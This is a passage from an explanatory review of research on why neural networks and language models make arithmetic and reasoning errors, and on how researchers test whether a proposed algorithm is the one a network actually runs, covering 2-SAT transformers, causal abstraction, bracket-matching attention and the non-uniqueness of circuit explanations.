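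Bie and colleagues offer a rival account of addition. They found that each borderline column has a roughly independent risk p of a mistaken carry, so a sum with n such columns avoids mistaken carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Sorting sums by their number of borderline columns would test this account better than plotting another curve. If carries are the main problem, 30-digit sums without borderline columns should be much easier than 30-digit sums with many of them. Attention to irrelevant digits would not obviously explain a large difference.

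A similar dispute concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. He later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step and the other half a 20 per cent risk. The average risk is 10.5 per cent at the first step but only about 3 per cent after ten steps, because most of the hard tasks have already failed, while the risk within each task stays the same.

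Such a mixture always loses accuracy fastest at the start, so it cannot explain the flat beginning of the curves that Raju and Netrapalli found. Either errors become more likely as a calculation proceeds, or every step is harder in a longer calculation. Zhao tested the second possibility in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. This fits the idea that irrelevant tokens disturb every step. The experiments test that idea more directly than a fitted curve does, although longer prompts could cause errors in other ways.

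### Networks that learn the leading digits first

The form of a network's wrong answers is also evidence of what it has learned. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. Schoolbook addition starts with the units, but the networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units, even when they had to write the units first. Partway through training, a network's answers therefore resemble approximations. For 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, it might get the 17 right and guess the last two digits. The Collatz networks learned in the opposite direction, starting with the last binary digits.

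Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how much each input digit helps predict the total on its own. A large leading digit makes a large total more likely, so it helps predict the thousands digit from the start. A single units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the total, because the other three numbers are random. In lower columns, an input digit becomes useful once the network can determine the carry from that column to the next one on the left. For example, in a column with just two digits and no incoming carry, a 1 that produces a carry must have been added to a 9, so the column's answer is 0.

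If this is right, a network that cannot learn the leading digits should not learn the lower ones either. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, and accuracy on the lower digits stayed near chance. The same happened when they kept the answers correct but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit, so label noise was not the cause.

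When multiplying by a single digit, networks learned the digits of the product from both ends rather than steadily improving an approximation. The units digit was among the first learned because it depends only on the last digits of the two inputs. In sorting, some wrong answers combined parts of different numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, a network might output 6582 and 6689, which are close to the right values but were never in the list.

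*Close enough?* (2026) found another regularity in the errors of a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even in 92.7 per cent of cases, compared with 44.4 per cent expected by chance. A general noise rate predicts how often a model errs, but not a pattern like this.

### Right size, wrong sign

Sign errors are a clear case of a model following an algorithm but making one mistake. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a 4×4 determinant for which Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83. The standard method alternates between adding and subtracting terms. The model computed every product correctly but wrote one minus sign where a plus sign belonged. The term must have been −120, since subtracting it instead of adding it raised the total by 240.

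Models can also fail in different ways on larger problems. In LinAlg-Bench, the researchers' earlier test of ten language models, sign errors made up 33 per cent of failures on 3×3 matrices, and made-up or abandoned calculations made up 17 per cent. On 5×5 matrices, the share of sign errors fell to 17 per cent, while the share of made-up or abandoned calculations rose to 47 per cent. A drop in accuracy as problems grow can therefore include both mistakes in carrying out a sound procedure and cases where the model stops following the procedure.

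Agarwal and colleagues collected sign errors that five open models made on determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign at each use. Wrong minuses outnumbered wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491. This imbalance looks more like a bias than like the zero-mean errors in the accumulated-error model, though the tasks differ.

They then converted the activations at each layer into logits for plus and minus. In 70 to 100 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead over the correct one was largest in the last quarter of the layers. They also found a direction in the activations associated with writing a minus, and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most. If this direction controlled the error, subtracting it should have flipped the sign.

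The intervention's success varied widely. On held-out errors, it flipped 13 of 14 wrong minuses for Llama-3.3-70B on integration by parts, but only about 4 per cent for Phi-4 on either task. Phi-4's errors were nonetheless the most consistently located, with 97 per cent of the peaks in the last quarter for determinants and 100 per cent for integration. About 15 of its layers wrote the sign redundantly, and the wrong sign led by a very large margin. Agarwal and colleagues predicted before the test that Phi-4 would resist the intervention.

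Even where the intervention worked, it changed correct minus signs as well as wrong ones. When applied to Llama's correct determinants, it spoiled 131 of 138 minus signs and none of 72 plus signs. The direction encoded the minus sign itself, so using it to repair an answer requires already knowing that the minus is wrong.

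## Checking that a proposed algorithm is the one the network runs

An intervention that changes a network's answers shows that the altered part matters, but not that the network runs a particular algorithm. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving. It helps to separate three claims that an explanation may make:

- It predicts the network's answers on new inputs.
- It predicts how those answers change when someone alters the network's activations.
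- It is the only account that does so.

Researchers can test predictions directly. Uniqueness is much harder to establish, and experiments on small networks suggest that it often fails.

### A network that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed a set of tests and applied them to a transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause requires at least one of two things to hold. For example:

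(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B or C).

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Here the first two clauses require B to be true whether A is true or false. The last clause then requires C to be true, so making all three variables true satisfies the formula. Adding the clause (not B or not C) makes the formula unsatisfiable, since C would have to be both true and false.

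The obvious method is to try every assignment. Five variables have 32 assignments, but 50 variables have more than 10¹⁵. A much faster textbook method treats each clause as a pair of implications. For example, (A or B) means that if A is false then B is true, and if B is false then A is true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, these implications lead from its being true to its being false and back again. In the longer example, if B is false then A is true, so B is true. If B is true then C is true, so B is false.

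Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 1.2 million formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. The network was right on 99.76 per cent of new formulas. They concluded that it tested assignments, which is feasible when there are only 32, instead of using the faster method.

At the second variable of each clause, the first layer attended mainly to that variable and the one before it, which suggested that it collects the whole clause at this position. The second layer read mostly from these positions, but its attention patterns did not show how it reached an answer. The MLP was more informative. Only 34 of its 512 neurons noticeably affected the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each was active mostly for formulas that particular assignments satisfy.

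Palumbo and colleagues show how a neuron could test whether a particular assignment satisfies a formula. Suppose the neuron is active by default, and each clause that is false under the assignment strongly lowers the neuron's activation. The neuron then stays active only if the formula contains no such clause, which means the assignment satisfies the formula.

They wrote two sets of rules for the 34 neurons. Under the simple rules, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. Neuron 36's list, for instance, has one assignment, with the first two variables true and the other three false. The detailed rules, which a program fitted to the activations, add exceptions. For example, neuron 36 stays off if a certain other assignment also satisfies the formula.

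### Four tests of the explanation

The explanation has three stages: read the clauses, test assignments, and answer "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active. Comparing these stages with the network requires a translation from activations to symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another from symbols back to activations. Palumbo and colleagues then require four conditions, which they call axioms, to hold for nearly every input:

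1. **Prefix equivalence.** Running the explanation from the input up to a given stage gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations at that stage.
2. **Component equivalence.** The same is true of a single stage when it starts from the network's own activations.
3. **Prefix replaceability.** Replacing everything in the network up to a given stage with the explanation does not change the network's answer.
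4. **Component replaceability.** Replacing a single stage does not change the answer.

The table gives upper limits, with 95 per cent confidence, on how often each condition failed on test formulas. Where there are two figures, the first is for the detailed neuron rules and the second for the simple ones.

| Condition | Reading clauses (%) | Testing assignments (%) | Giving the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
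| Prefix equivalence | under 0.01 | 18.2 / 30.9 | 1.28 / 0.29 |
| Component equivalence | under 0.01 | 18.2 / 30.9 | 0.43 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18 | 1.28 / 0.29 | 1.28 / 0.29 |
| Component replaceability | 4.18 | 1.28 / 0.29 | 0.43 |

The clauses matched in every test formula, if (A or B) counts as the same clause as (B or A). But replacing the first layer's activations with standard ones for the same clauses changed about 4 per cent of the answers. The original activations must therefore contain something that affects the answer but isn't in the list of clauses.

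The failure rates for the neurons look high partly because one wrong prediction among the 34 counts as a failure. If mistakes were independent, a failure rate of 18.2 per cent would mean that each rule was right about 99.4 per cent of the time.

The low disagreement rates for the final answer are weaker evidence than they seem. The published simple rules together cover all 32 assignments, so an explanation that uses them solves every formula correctly and disagrees with the network about as often as the network makes a mistake. The textbook method is also always correct, so it would agree with the network just as often. The evidence that the network tests assignments comes from its neurons.

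The detailed rules match the neurons' activations better but the network's answers worse. This is probably because two of the 32 assignments in the published list do not activate any neuron under these rules. The rules therefore predict that the network will reject formulas that only those assignments satisfy, but the network usually accepts them.

The last stage also simplifies what the network does. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but when they inserted the explanation into the network, they set active neurons to 2. Without this increase, the replacement changed about 25 per cent of answers with the detailed rules and 13 per cent with the simple ones. In some cases, the network probably adds up moderate activity from several neurons instead of relying on one.

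If so, many of its errors should be on formulas that only one assignment satisfies, since few neurons would support the right answer. Sorting the errors by number of satisfying assignments would test this. A proposed algorithm that always gives the right answer cannot predict any of these errors.

Palumbo and colleagues also showed why testing each stage separately is not enough. They altered the explanation to replace 1 per cent of clauses with random ones, which affected nearly one formula in ten. The separate tests of the later stages gave the same results as before, but when they ran the whole explanation from the start, its disagreement with the network's answers rose from 1.28 to 3.15 per cent.

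Palumbo and colleagues rechecked the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in a network that adds modulo 113. The conditions held on every test pair, but only when the researchers treated two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later stages. When they instead compared the sines and cosines of the sum, rounded to one decimal place, the equivalence tests failed completely. The recheck is therefore stronger evidence for the algorithm's effect on the answer than for its exact intermediate values.

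### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal abstraction* is another way to compare an algorithm with a network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network and runs both on two inputs. The researcher then copies one variable's value from the algorithm's first run into its second, and copies the matching activations from the network's first run into its second. If the explanation is right, the network's new answer should match the algorithm's.

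Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher thinks certain neurons hold S. If they do, copying their activations from the run on (4, 6, 9), where S is 10, into the run on (1, 2, 3) should change the answer from 6 to 10 + 3 = 13.

| What the copied neurons hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
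| a | 9 |
| b | 10 |
| a + b | 13 |
| b + c | 16 |
| a + b + c | 19 |

A single swap might give the predicted answer by luck, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Even a perfect score does not show that the neurons hold the sum of a and b. If they held a and b separately, copying both would also give 13, although the network had not yet added them. Swaps also cannot show whether neurons hold a positive number x or its reciprocal 1/x, because later neurons could convert one into the other. Palumbo and colleagues discuss an example of this kind, and their own tests can distinguish the two only if the translations between activations and symbols have to be simple, such as linear functions.

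*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is represented. For that, the researcher also has to assign each variable a separate part of the network.

### Different attention patterns for the same task

Attention patterns helped explain the first layer of the 2-SAT network, but they can be misleading. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers to predict closing brackets. After "[()", for example, the only possible closing bracket is "]". The textbook algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its closing bracket appears. One might therefore expect a transformer to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen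 such patterns.

Wen and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Under some technical assumptions, such a network can predict perfectly for sequences of any length only if the effects of each matched pair of brackets cancel out. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier bracket the same weight. In "[()", the round brackets cancel and leave the square one. If several brackets are still open, the network can use their depths to tell which one to close next. In an experiment, networks with uniform attention were more than 99 per cent accurate.

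Ordinary training also produced very different patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. The sequences used two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the networks were at least 97 per cent accurate on new sequences of this kind.

The researchers then compared the attention patterns of networks trained from 40 random starting points, using the sum of squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 for networks that received each bracket's position and 2.27 for those that did not, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Restricting the first layer's output to type and depth removed most of the variation, lowering the average to 0.24.

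This is good evidence against inferring an algorithm from attention alone. It is weaker evidence that the networks used different algorithms, because their other parts could compensate for differences in attention.

All the networks did well on short sequences, but they were much less accurate on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Among those with the restricted first layer, accuracy tended to be lower when matched pairs cancelled less completely. Adding a penalty during training that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. Cancellation, a property identified from the theory of the task, therefore helped to predict failures on long sequences.

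### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues found far more than two explanations for the small XOR network that fits two different algorithms. They first found 85 circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. Starting instead from the two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with a perfect score on value swaps.

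When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise the researchers added, and so provides little evidence to rule out alternatives. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, although the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates. But a network trained on a larger task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

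Some of these explanations may describe the same algorithm in different places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits carry out identical functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Conclusions can also depend on the choice of intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero can lead to completely different conclusions than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

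### When the mapping does the work

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often rotate the activations before swapping part of them. A rotation is a simple linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated.

One can prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, with a perfect score on value swaps. The most important assumption is that each layer retains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then calculate the algorithm's variables from that information and choose activations that lead to the required answer, so the map performs the computation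 that the explanation attributes to the network.

In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations to map between the network and this algorithm, the algorithm fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. When they used a small neural network as the map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. With the most complicated maps, the algorithm scored more than 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

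They found the same problem in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn this around training step 3,000. Yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores both before and throughout training. A model with random weights cannot do the task, so the high score before training must have come from the map. With a linear map, the score came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

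The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it. In the experiment with four vectors, an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small.

### Restricting the maps or accepting several explanations

One reply is to allow only simple maps, which makes a high score more informative, especially if an untrained network scores poorly with the same kind of map. But a simple map may fail to isolate a variable that the network does store, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Simple maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unconnected features, for example by making a subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is singular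 or plural.

The 2-SAT study is less vulnerable to this objection. Its translation identifies each clause by finding the most similar vector in a fixed reference set, and uses a threshold to decide whether a neuron is active. Neither step could determine whether a formula is satisfiable. Still, the study does not show that its explanation is unique, and each of its two sets of neuron rules outperforms the other on some tests.

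Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter tests that also justify leaving out the rest of the network.

An explanation may not have to be unique. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) relates this to constructive empiricism, the philosophical view that scientists can accept a theory because it predicts observations correctly, without believing that it describes a hidden reality.

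How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the 2-SAT network's answers can use the textbook method, even though the network does not use it. Predicting the answers after one of the 34 neurons is switched off requires an account of what that neuron does. If two accounts predict different answers, switching off the neuron can help decide between them.
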